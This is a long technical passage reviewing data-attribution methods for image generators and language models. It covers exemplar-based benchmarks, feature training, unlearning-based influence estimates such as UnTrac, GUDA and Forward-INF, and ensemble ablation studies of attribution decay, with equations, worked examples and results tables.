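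In the test, a method ranks a pool of images for each generated image. The pool contains the exemplars and a million random images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. Recall@10 is the share of the true exemplars that appear in the top ten. Random ranking would score about 0.00001.

Wang and colleagues mostly tested image features, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a picture. The method ranks candidates by how similar their features are to the generated image's, without using the generator. The table shows recall@10 for five sets of features, before and after training on the benchmark's known pairs.

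| Features | Objects, before | Objects, after | Styles, before | Styles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (trained on images without labels) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ViT (image classifier) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CLIP (matches images with captions) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| SSCD (detects copies) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ALADIN (describes artistic style) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

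General-purpose features did better than specialised ones. Even on styles, the features designed to describe style were worse than DINO, ViT and CLIP before training.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of exemplars and prompts. Before any training on the benchmark, DINO had a recall of 0.39 on one group of object classes and 0.71 on the other. Its recall was 0.66 on prompts that kept the object realistic and 0.45 on prompts that asked for a different medium. Wang and colleagues point out that a charcoal picture of a bird could reasonably be attributed to either charcoal pictures or photographs of birds, but the benchmark counts only the exemplar as correct.

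### Training features on known pairs

To adapt the features, Wang and colleagues kept each network fixed and trained two linear maps on top of it, one for exemplars and one for generated images. If tᵢ is the resulting feature vector of exemplar i, scaled to length 1, and sᵢ is that of an image generated from it, the loss for the pair is

−log [e^(tᵢ·sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(tᵢ·sⱼ)] − log [e^(tᵢ·sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ·sᵢ)].

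The first term is low when the exemplar is more similar to its own generated image than to the other generated images in the batch. The second is low when the generated image is more similar to its own exemplar than to other exemplars. Wang and colleagues left LAION images out of this comparison because the maps might otherwise have learned only to tell ImageNet photographs from LAION ones. Telling the two datasets apart could still raise scores in the test, where nearly all the wrong answers come from LAION.

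They also added a penalty that keeps each map close to a rotation, which preserves most of what the original features represent. Without the penalty, the maps overfitted, and CLIP's recall on styles fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Maps trained with the penalty on one group of objects and styles also improved results on object classes and painters absent from their training data.

It is less clear that the features capture influence. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues captioned real images with a captioning model and had the original Stable Diffusion generate pictures from the captions. The generator had not been tuned on these real images, so only the caption linked each one to its generated picture. Training on these pairs raised CLIP's average recall from 0.271 to 0.359, compared with 0.363 for the same number of benchmark pairs. DINO's recall rose from 0.376 to 0.393 with the control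 pairs and to 0.406 with the benchmark pairs. Most of the improvement, and nearly all of it for CLIP, therefore came from learning to match generated pictures with real ones.

In *Unsupervised Synthetic Image Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjusted the features of real and generated images to make the components within each group more independent of each other, without using data on which exemplar belonged to which picture. With DINO, the average share of exemplars in the top five was 0.386, compared with 0.379 for training on the pairs. Their method also outperformed paired training with ViT, but did worse with CLIP. They attribute the weaker results of paired training to ambiguous pairs.

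### Turning similarities into shares

A ranking doesn't show how much more one image matters than another, which someone would need to know to divide a payment. Wang and colleagues therefore convert similarities into shares that add up to 100%. If s is a candidate's similarity to the generated image and s₀ is the highest similarity in the pool, the candidate's share is

max(0, e^((s − s₀)/τ) − c) / (the sum of the same expression over all candidates).

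The temperature τ controls how quickly shares fall as similarity drops, and the threshold c sets small shares to zero. Suppose three candidates have similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, with τ = 0.05 and c = 0.1. The exponentials, scaled so that the largest is 1, are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. Subtracting c and setting negative values to zero leaves 0.90, 0.27 and 0, so the shares are about 77%, 23% and 0%.

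With τ = 1 and no threshold, the shares would be useless. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no image could get more than about 7.4 times the share of another, and in a pool of a million images every share would be below 0.001%. Wang and colleagues therefore use the benchmark to calibrate τ and c. They choose the values that bring the calculated shares closest, on average, to a target that divides 100% equally among the exemplars and gives every other image nothing.

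This target makes the shares hard to interpret as amounts of influence. A model tuned on one photograph of a cat learned most of what it knows about cats, sofas and watercolours from its pretraining images, but the target gives those images 0%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy. For an object model, a share of 40% is better understood as an estimated probability that the candidate is the exemplar than as 40% of the credit for the picture.

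An ordinary Stable Diffusion image has no exemplar, but the formula still gives training images shares of influence that add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues applied it to such images and found that high shares went to related pictures, such as paintings of the Last Supper. When LAION contained many similar pictures, the shares were spread more evenly among them. When a generated image nearly copied a training image, the copied image and others like it got high shares, and the shares dropped sharply after them. These results are plausible, but nobody retrained the model to check them.

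### From one exemplar to one image among millions

Tuning establishes that the exemplar influences the model's output, but this influence is unusually strong and recent. An object model trains on its single exemplar for 125 steps and then stops, so no later training can weaken the effect. In pretraining, each image is one of many millions, and later steps keep changing the parameters. The tuned model's prompt also includes V\*, a word reserved for the exemplar, while ordinary prompts have no such word for a single training image.

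*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) measured how closely several versions of Stable Diffusion imitated particular people and artists. The imitation score was close to zero for people with few training images and rose with the number of images. One photograph of a person in the pretraining data will therefore usually leave no recognisable likeness, whereas tuning is designed to produce one from a single picture.

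The benchmark is also biased towards influence that is easy to see. Wang and colleagues removed object categories in which the tuned models' pictures didn't match the exemplar well. This makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves out training images that affect a picture without resembling it. The benchmark contains no examples that work against an output, so it can't test whether a method gives them negative scores.

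A method can also score low without being wrong. *Concept-TRAK* uses a version of the benchmark in which the generator's weights stay frozen and only the representation of V\* is trained. On 48 samples, TRAK had a recall@10 of 0.04, while Concept-TRAK, which measures influence on V\* alone, reached 0.955. TRAK measures influence on the whole picture, so it may have found images that did affect the picture's style or background. Concept-TRAK's high score is also not direct evidence of accuracy about pretraining, because its formula is based on gradients with respect to the generator's weights, which the exemplar never changed in this version.

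Wang and colleagues tested how far their results generalise by tuning Stable Diffusion on sets of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 unrelated photographs from MS-COCO. For sets of 10 and 100, features that did well on the original benchmark also tended to find these photographs, and training the features on the benchmark usually helped. The relationship was weaker for 1,000 photographs. Every set was the last data the model trained on, so the experiment varies how many images share the influence but not how recently the model saw them.

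A more direct test is to delete the top-ranked images and retrain from scratch. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* reports this test for 110 pictures from a smaller generator, trained on about 118,000 MS-COCO images, and measures how much the retrained model's loss rises on each picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, added features trained to reproduce an unlearning method's rankings. The table shows the rise in loss, in thousandths, by number of images removed. A larger rise means the removed images mattered more.

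| How the images were chosen | 500 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| CLIP | 4.18 | 4.69 | 6.44 |
| CLIP, trained on the benchmark | 4.35 | 4.92 | 6.94 |
| DINO | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 |
| DINO, trained on the benchmark | 4.75 | 5.53 | 8.11 |
| DINO with caption features | 4.88 | 5.55 | 8.02 |
| The same, trained on unlearning rankings | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |

All the image features did better than random choice, so similarity is some evidence of influence here. But training on the benchmark made little or no difference to DINO, and CLIP's gains were not much larger than the standard errors. Training on unlearning rankings helped considerably more. This comparison isn't quite fair, because those rankings came from the same generator and dataset as the test, while the benchmark's pairs came from Stable Diffusion.

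The two tests can also rank methods differently. D-TRAK, a version of TRAK adapted to diffusion models, beat both sets of benchmark-trained features in the retraining test. In the unlearning paper's test on 20 personalised models, it beat those features on styles but did worse on objects. Unlearning matched them on objects and beat them on styles. The tests used different generators, and 20 models is a small sample, but someone choosing a method by its object score could have picked one that is worse at finding images whose removal matters.

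The unlearning paper concludes that the benchmark has "limited generalization" to larger training sets, but calls it "the only tractable evaluation" for large text-to-image models at the time. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion, a good score shows that a method can find a picture that dominated the final stage of training, but not that it can find the pretraining images whose removal would have changed an ordinary generated picture, or estimate how much each contributed.

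Some later work on smaller generators removes training images and retrains the model, sharing the retraining between queries to save computation. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) takes the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated pictures and removes them all together, which can be up to 40% of the data. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) also removes the top 2% for all its queries at once, then regenerates the pictures from the same starting noise. A picture may therefore change because an image selected for a different query was removed.

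## How does unlearning estimate influence?

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data, without full retraining. Researchers first developed it to remove sensitive data from models, but it can also estimate influence. If a model does worse on a query after unlearning a training example, that example probably helped the model with the query. Alternatively, the model can unlearn the query, and the training examples on which it then gets worse receive the highest influence scores.

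### Unlearning the training data

In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov unlearn the training data with a method called UnTrac. Starting from the trained parameters θ*, it takes repeated steps of gradient ascent on the data whose influence is in question:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(z, θ).

This is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed, so the model gets worse at predicting z. The attribution score is the resulting rise in the query's loss,

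L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ*),

where θ′ stands for the parameters after unlearning.

UnTrac scores whole datasets, such as Wikipedia or a collection of books, rather than single documents. To check the scores, Isonuma and Titov retrained the model several times, leaving out one dataset each time. They kept the number of training steps the same by drawing more examples from the other datasets, because leaving out a large dataset would otherwise also have shortened the training.

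Unlearning might mainly damage the model's ability to answer in a particular format. Suppose the query asks which number comes after 0, and an unrelated training task asks for the length of a word, also as a numeral. If unlearning that task stops the model from writing numerals, the task will look influential. Isonuma and Titov tested for this by fine-tuning T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on two mixtures of four small tasks. In both mixtures, UnTrac scored the two related tasks above the two unrelated ones, as retraining did. However, UnTrac gave an unrelated task a clearly higher score when its answers had the same format as the query's, while retraining showed little difference between the formats.

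They then pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on eight datasets and tested which ones made it more likely to produce toxic text, biased text or false answers. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the effects of retraining, first for datasets of equal size and then for datasets of unequal size. UnTrac-Inv is a version that unlearns the queries instead of the training data.

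| Method | Toxic, equal | Biased, equal | False, equal | Toxic, unequal | Biased, unequal | False, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Influence functions | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| Dot product of gradients | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

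Both versions of UnTrac had a positive correlation in every column, and the older methods did not. But each correlation compares only eight datasets, though Isonuma and Titov averaged it over several subsets of the queries. They also chose the unlearning settings using the toxic-text test, so the results in those columns may be too favourable.

The older methods are closely related to UnTrac. If unlearning takes a single plain gradient step on the whole dataset, the query's loss rises by about η times the dot product of gradients, ∇L(q, θ*) · ∇L(z, θ*). If it takes one step of Newton's method, the rise is approximately the influence function. Isonuma and Titov found that a single step gave poor results, and suggest this is one reason the older methods do worse.

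Unlearning one pretraining dataset took about four hours on one GPU. This is manageable for eight datasets but not for millions of separate documents, so unlearning training data directly is mainly useful for groups of documents.

### Unlearning a class of images

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses the direct route to estimate which group of training images contributed most to a picture from a diffusion model. For each group, it compares the original model with one that has unlearned that group, using the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives to an image. The group's score is the picture's ELBO under the original model minus its ELBO under the unlearned one.

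Gradient ascent only pushes a model away from its old predictions, whereas GUDA also gives it new ones. For a noisy picture of a horse, a diffusion model has learned to predict the noise whose removal would leave that horse. To unlearn horses, GUDA changes the target to the noise whose removal would leave one of the nearest images from the other classes, averaged over ten such images with more weight on the closer ones. The loss is

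(average of ‖ε(x) − ε_new(x)‖² over noisy horses) + λ × (average of ‖ε(x) − ε_old(x)‖² over other noisy images),

where ε(x) is the model's prediction, ε_new(x) is the new target and ε_old(x) is the original model's prediction. The second term discourages the model from forgetting everything else.

The new targets come from an unlearning method called ReTrack. Its full loss is equivalent to the ordinary training loss on the remaining images, which gives a mathematical reason to expect a result like retraining. The version in GUDA makes approximations, such as using only ten neighbours, and Murata and colleagues give no bound on the resulting error.

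Murata and colleagues tested the approximation on CIFAR-10. They retrained ten models from scratch, each without one of the ten classes, and made ten matching models by unlearning. They then generated 2,048 images with the original model and, for each image, compared each method's ranking of the classes with the ranking from retraining. The table includes DAS, a gradient-based method for diffusion models, and CLIP feature similarity. For DAS and TRAK, they combined the scores of individual training images into class scores.

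| Method | Same top class as retraining | Spearman correlation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2 h 2 min |
| GUDA with a different unlearning loss | 61.9% | 0.241 | 1 h 33 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35 h 24 min |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | under 1 min |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 0.030 | 30 h 58 min |
| Retraining | | | 207 h 47 min |

GUDA found the most influential class about as often as DAS did, in much less time. But all the methods ranked the full set of ten classes poorly. One possible reason is that a picture of a horse depends mostly on training images of horses, and the other nine classes differ much less in their effects. Murata and colleagues retrained only one model for each class they left out, so part of the order they measured among those nine may be noise.

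Even the most influential class depends on how one measures the retrained models. When Murata and colleagues used an estimate of the log-probability itself instead of the ELBO, that class stayed the same for only 68.3% of pictures. With this estimate, GUDA agreed with retraining on the most influential class for 64.5% of pictures, and DAS for 63.9%.

The term that protects other images may also hide indirect influence. If training on horses helped the model learn to draw deer, a model retrained without horses would draw deer less well. But this term trains the unlearned model to match the original on deer, including anything the original learned about them from horses. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that the term biases the result away from the retrained model.

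Models that follow prompts need a further change. Removing every training image in a certain style also removes the prompts that describe that style, so the remaining data doesn't show how the model should respond to them. GUDA therefore uses the response to a similar prompt, with the same object but a description of another style, for example "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading".

Murata and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on images in 60 artistic styles. They compared 16 unlearned models with 16 models fine-tuned again, each without one style. GUDA's top style matched the one found by fine-tuning again for 45.6% of 320 pictures, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and about 6% expected from random choice among the 16 styles. All the models started from the same pretrained Stable Diffusion, so the test covers only what the model learned about a style in fine-tuning.

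A 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, several of whom worked on GUDA, also used unlearning to score individual training examples for text-to-music models.

### Unlearning the generated image

Scoring every image in MS-COCO by the direct route would take 118,287 separate rounds of unlearning. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* reverses the procedure to avoid this. The model unlearns the generated image once, and each training image's score is the rise in its own loss:

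score(z, q) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ*).

If we only maximise the loss on the generated image q, the model forgets unrelated things too, and the losses of training images rise for reasons that have nothing to do with q. The researchers therefore treat q as a training example with a negative weight, and look for parameters that minimise

L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ) − L(q, θ).

Calculating the first n terms at every step would mean going through the whole dataset. Near the trained parameters, though, their sum is roughly a constant plus a quadratic, because its gradient is close to zero there. The objective then becomes

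(n/2) × (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*) − L(q, θ).

F is the Fisher information matrix, which for a diffusion model is a Gauss-Newton approximation of the Hessian. The researchers keep only its diagonal, which they estimate by averaging the squares of the training gradients. A parameter with a large entry in F strongly affects the training images, so the penalty for moving it is high. Researchers in continual learning use the same penalty to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones.

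To minimise this objective, they use a simplified Newton step of size α:

θ ← θ + (α/n) F⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ).

This raises the loss on q mainly by moving parameters that matter little to the training images. If two parameters have the same gradient but entries of 1 and 0.01 in F, the second moves 100 times as far.

The method also leaves most of the network unchanged, updating only the key and value weights in the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture. The keys help determine which parts of the picture match each word, and the values determine how the word changes those parts. When the researchers removed the 4,000 top-ranked images for each picture and retrained, the loss on the picture rose by 0.0098 if unlearning had updated only these weights and by 0.0084 if it had updated all the network's weights. With 500 images removed, the difference was negligible (0.0056 and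 0.0055).

### The link to influence functions

The first unlearning step moves the parameters by γ F⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ*), where γ = α/n. If this is a small step, the loss on a training image changes by approximately its gradient times the shift:

L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ*) ≈ γ ∇L(z, θ*)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ*).

To first order, one small step of unlearning with γ = 1/n therefore gives the same scores as the influence function with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. A different γ changes the size of the scores but not their order.

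The two methods give different scores when unlearning takes larger steps or more of them. Unlearning recalculates the query's gradient after each step and measures the new losses on the training images directly instead of extrapolating along a straight line. This accounts for some of the curvature that influence functions ignore, but it doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to that of retraining.

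For example, suppose a model has fitted the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, and the query is 5. With squared distance as the loss, the exact curvature is 2, which we use as F. One step with α = 1 moves the parameter from 4 to 3.75. The table compares the resulting scores with the true effect of deleting each number and refitting the mean.

| Training example | Deleting and refitting | Influence function | One unlearning step | Seven unlearning steps |
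|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 59.4 |
| 3 | −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.44 | 6.7 |
| 2 | −0.89 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.44 | −8.4 |

After one step, the unlearning scores are within 0.07 of the influence function's scores. After seven steps, the parameter has moved to 0.23. The 3 now has a positive score, although it works against the query, because the model has moved so far that it fits the 3 badly too.

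The penalty should prevent this, since the full objective is lowest at about 3.67. But the update above leaves out the penalty's gradient, which would pull the parameters back towards θ*. This gradient is zero at the first step, so omitting it only matters from the second step on. Without the gradient, the number and size of the steps determine how far the model moves. The researchers report that including it changed their results little.

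Extra steps also don't close the warm-start gap, because unlearning still starts from the trained parameters.

### When the two directions agree

The reversed method assumes that the training examples that would lose most if the model unlearned the query are also the ones whose removal would hurt the query most. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, proposed that influence is roughly symmetric in this way. They compare two quantities:

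- how much the loss on q rises when we train without z
- how much the loss on z falls when we add q to the training set

The symmetry is exact for influence functions. The Hessian is a symmetric matrix, so

∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*) = ∇L(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ*).

It also holds for TracIn, which multiplies the same two gradients at every checkpoint. But both methods are approximations, so Ko and colleagues also compared the two directions by retraining.

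Ko and colleagues first used logistic regression, where a deterministic algorithm removes nearly all the noise, and took the ten test images with the highest loss. The average Pearson correlation between the two directions was above 0.96 on each of three image datasets. The Spearman correlations were lower, between 0.73 and 0.90. They suggest this is because many training images have almost the same influence, which makes their ranking unstable.

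For a convolutional network, the effects of single images were too small to measure, so the experiment used 30 groups of training images and a clean test set. The groups had different proportions of wrong labels, from none to all, to make the effects large enough to measure. The Spearman correlation was 0.99 on two of the datasets and 0.88 on CIFAR-10. A group with mostly wrong labels will do badly in both directions, so the test shows that the reversal can separate good data from bad, but it is weaker evidence for ordinary images with correct labels.

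The argument from symmetry applies only to small changes. Ko and colleagues note that current theory doesn't adequately describe the removal or addition of whole groups. Even for single examples, the two directions differ when some examples have high leverage, meaning that they supply a large share of the curvature. In logistic regression, the leverage correction multiplies the effect of removing z by 1/(1 − h), where h is the leverage of z. The correction for adding the query depends on the query's leverage, so it is the same for every z. Removing a training example with a leverage of 0.5 therefore has twice the effect that the symmetric formula gives, and the reversed estimate leaves out this factor of two.

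Duplicates cause another difference, as they do for gradient-based scores. The reversed method may give both copies of a photograph the same high score, even though deleting one copy would change little.

Ko and colleagues' own method, Forward-INF, runs plain gradient ascent on the query, then measures the rise in loss on each training example. It needs gradients only for the query. For one image classifier they tested, computing a gradient took up to about 11 times as long as computing a loss, so this saves a lot of time when there are many training examples and few queries.

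To test Forward-INF, the researchers used training images as queries and checked whether it ranked the same image first. It did for all the CIFAR-10 queries and 95% of the CIFAR-100 queries, compared with 45% and 0% for the best setting of influence functions and 6% and 10% for the best setting of TracIn. An attribution method should pass this test, but it is easy for Forward-INF, which has just raised the loss on the image it should rank first, and finding a different image that influenced the query is harder.

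### Retraining without the top-ranked images

The image-unlearning researchers compared their method with image features, TRAK and D-TRAK in the MS-COCO retraining test. For each generated picture, this test deletes the training images that a method ranks highest and trains a new generator without them. The table shows how much the loss on each picture rose, in thousandths, and the mean squared difference, in hundredths, between the original picture and the one the new generator made from the same noise and prompt.

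| How they chose the images | Loss: 500 removed | 1,000 | 4,000 | Picture: 500 removed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| DINO features | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.1 |

Unlearning raised the loss the most, but its lead over D-TRAK was at most 0.2 thousandths, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.33. D-TRAK clearly changed the pictures more by squared difference, but the two methods were about equal by CLIP features. The loss rises even after random deletions, probably because the original model made these pictures and any newly trained model fits them slightly less well.

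Removing the 500 images that unlearning ranked highest, 0.42% of the dataset, raised the loss as much as removing about 57,500 random images, or nearly half the dataset. The equivalent number of random images was 55,800 for D-TRAK and 44,300 for DINO. The effects of the deletions were also fairly specific. In a check on 40 of the queries, pictures of unrelated subjects changed no more than they do after random deletions, even with 4,000 images removed.

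This is strong evidence that the method finds images that matter as a group, at least for a small generator, but not that its individual scores are accurate.

The method takes a lot of computation. Unlearning one picture took about two minutes, but calculating the loss on all the training images took about 20 hours, longer than the 16 hours it took to train a generator. This calculation must be repeated for every new query. In 2025, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues avoided repeating it by training features to imitate the unlearning rankings, which reduced attribution to a similarity search. The features lost little accuracy on the same test. Removing their top 4,000 images raised the loss by 9.35 thousandths, compared with 9.8 for unlearning itself.

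*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* suggests why unlearning beat image features on models personalised to an artistic style. Image features don't always show whether a picture should count as an instance of its style or of its subject, whereas unlearning uses the generator itself. Having the exemplars' made-up word, V\*, in the prompts also helped. Scores were lower without it, although the method still did well overall.

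The reversed method did much worse in the test of 16 artistic styles. Murata and colleagues adapted it to groups by adding up the scores of the images in each style, and it picked the same top style as retraining only 4.7% of the time, slightly less than chance. They conclude that scores from unlearning a single picture don't capture the effect of removing a whole style. But they scored only 20 of the 400 images in each style, which may partly explain the result. Even with this small sample, the reversed method took about 159 hours, compared with 9 for GUDA and 46 for retraining, because it had to unlearn each of the 320 pictures separately. Unlearning the groups takes less time when there are few groups and many queries.

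### Choosing how to unlearn

Plain gradient ascent often fails to estimate influence in large models. In the MS-COCO test, the images it selected were no better than random ones, whether it took one step or ten. Isonuma and Titov found a similar result with language models. On toxic text, UnTrac's correlation with retraining was −0.15 with plain gradient steps and 0.42 with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Dividing by the Fisher matrix also rescales the steps. For a single step, this rescaling is the only difference from plain ascent, because the penalty has no gradient at the starting point.

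Rescaling and updating fewer weights also reduced collateral forgetting. The image-unlearning study had models unlearn 40 generated pictures and measured the mean squared difference in the models' output for those pictures and for unrelated prompts.

| Unlearning method | Picture to forget | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| Newton steps on all weights | 0.086 | 0.039 |
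| Newton steps on key and value weights | 0.093 | 0.022 |

The full method changed the target pictures most and everything else least, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of retraining. Retraining without the top 500 images changed the target pictures by only 0.054, and it changed unrelated ones by 0.041 because a new training run changes every picture somewhat. An unlearned model can therefore be useful for ranking training images even if it doesn't closely match the retrained model.

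The best time to stop unlearning differs between methods and models. One step was enough on MS-COCO, but 100 steps worked much better on personalised versions of Stable Diffusion. UnTrac's results stayed stable as unlearning continued. UnTrac-Inv did poorly throughout when it unlearned the queries one at a time. With batches of 256, it improved for the first few passes and then slowly got worse. GUDA picked the right CIFAR-10 class 61.0% of the time after 10 passes, 72.7% after 20 and 71.7% after 50.

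In these experiments, the researchers could tell which settings worked by comparing their results with retrained models or known exemplars. Someone using unlearning to avoid retraining has neither. To deal with this, Isonuma and Titov chose their settings once and kept them for every experiment. Ko and colleagues suggest using a training example as the query and adjusting the settings until the method ranks that example first. This requires no retraining, but settings that work well for finding an exact copy may not be the best for finding the other images that influenced a picture.

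## Can every output be traced to particular training data?

An unlearned model only approximates one that never saw the data. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoid this approximation by building an image generator from several diffusion models, each trained on a different but overlapping part of the data. The generator averages the models' predictions at every denoising step. To find out what image it would have produced without a certain photograph, they switch off every model trained on that photograph and generate the image again from the same random noise, a procedure they call ablation.

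### A case with three components

Suppose the training set has three images, A, B and C, and we use each one to train two of the three components:

| Image | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |

To remove A, we switch off components 1 and 2. This leaves component 3, which was trained only on B and C, so we don't have to train anything new. Removing B leaves component 2, and removing C leaves component 1.

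For example, suppose images A, B and C have brightnesses of 2, 4 and 9, and each component predicts the average brightness of its training images. The components predict 3, 5.5 and 6.5, and the full generator predicts their average, 5. Removing A changes the prediction to 6.5, removing B changes it to 5.5, and removing C changes it to 3. The largest change is 2, from removing C. Dai and Gifford call the largest change that any single removal causes the *counterfactual radius* of the output.

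The scheme works for large datasets because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of components. If there are 22 components and each image is used to train 11 of them, there are 705,432 combinations, enough to give every image in a dataset of 162,770 its own. Because all the combinations are the same size, switching off one image's components always leaves at least one component that was trained on any other given image. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, the 2024 preprint of this work, used 22 or 24 components in its main experiments.

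Ablation is exact in that the remaining components carry no trace of the removed image, but it also changes how much the other images count. With four components and six images, each in two components, removing one image leaves two components. One of the other five images is in both of them, so its share of the training data doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. The change in the output therefore reflects both the removal and this reweighting.

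### The evidence for attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA (celebrities' faces), MetFaces (faces from artworks) and ArtBench (paintings). They removed one image at a time in 16 ensembles, all the images of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two.

For each ensemble, they generated 25 to 100 pictures and calculated the average radius. They measured the change in a picture both by its pixels and by OpenCLIP, a network whose features reflect what an image shows. By both measures, the radius shrank as the training set grew, a trend they call *attribution decay*. The decline roughly followed a power law, which accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles for pixel distance and 59% for OpenCLIP.

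In one example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a portrait whose closest match was a 15th-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's works changed the portrait considerably. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works barely changed the picture.

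Each image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, but that is not the whole explanation for the trend. When they divided MNIST at random into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, the share removed stayed at about 1%. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 digits, even though each group grew from about 3 digits to about 85. It also fell when every image had the same number of training passes, and when the generator followed text prompts.

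In the most extreme case, no removal changed a single pixel in any of 14 digits, out of 3,731 from an ensemble that could draw only in black and white. According to the preprint, each removal for this ensemble took out a group of about 316 training images.

The evidence is thinner for artists than for single images. It comes from two ensembles trained on different collections, so the difference between them may partly reflect the kind of art in each collection rather than the amount. The trend also describes averages, which allow for exceptions. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which generators trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* therefore exaggerates in reporting that the models' outputs are "completely" unattributable.

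### Do ensembles stand for ordinary generators?

Nearly all these measurements come from ensembles, while most image generators are single networks. Dai and Gifford trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same datasets and compared image quality using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. The scores rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. In the preprint, the ensemble did worse than the single model when trained on 256 handwritten digits (6.2 against 4.5, where lower is better) and better when trained on 8,192 (2.0 against 3.7).

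MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) presents this comparison as a check that the ensembles still work as generators. The comparison doesn't show that they depend on their training data in the same way as single networks. Half of an ensemble's components never saw a given image, so averaging could dilute anything the other half memorised. But switching off half the components can also change the picture for reasons unrelated to the removed image, which would make the radius larger.

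Retraining is a more direct check. Dai and Gifford trained one conventional model on 256 MNIST digits and another on 1,024, then retrained each repeatedly, leaving out one digit each time, for a total of 1,282 models. The average radius was again smaller for the larger set, so attribution decay is not just a product of ablation, at least for small sets of simple images. Nobody has repeated this test with 162,770 faces, and commercial generators train on thousands of times more images than that.

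The retraining test also doesn't show that ablation and retraining pick out the same training images. The preprint compared the two methods indirectly, using models trained on 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, it checked whether the eight training images whose removal mattered most included any of the eight that looked most similar to the picture. They did in 272 cases with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two counts are close, but the overlaps may have occurred for different pictures.

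A faster approximation of ablation, based on derivatives, gave an overlap in 838 cases. Someone judging by eye would find its results far more convincing than those of the exact calculation.

### Removing larger groups

The 96 groups of digits were random, so each removal left plenty of similar digits behind. Removing all the images of one kind has a different result. In the preprint, when ensembles lost a whole class of digits or clothing, they generated that class less often, and retrained models mostly did the same. (Pullovers appeared to become more common after retraining without them, probably because the program that labelled the pictures mistook dresses and shirts for pullovers.)

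Small groups of images can also matter if they are well chosen, as the 500 top-ranked images did in the MS-COCO retraining test. The generator in that test had a training set nearly as large as the largest ensemble's. A generator can therefore depend strongly on a small part of its data without depending much on any single image.

Dai and Gifford accept that their findings don't rule out attribution to groups. Researchers usually test attribution methods by removing many images at once, they note, so these methods can do well even if single images have almost no effect. But they doubt that improving such methods will make it possible to attribute pictures to individual images, people or artists. The 500 images in the MS-COCO test may have come from hundreds of photographers, so finding them wouldn't by itself identify anyone whose work was essential.

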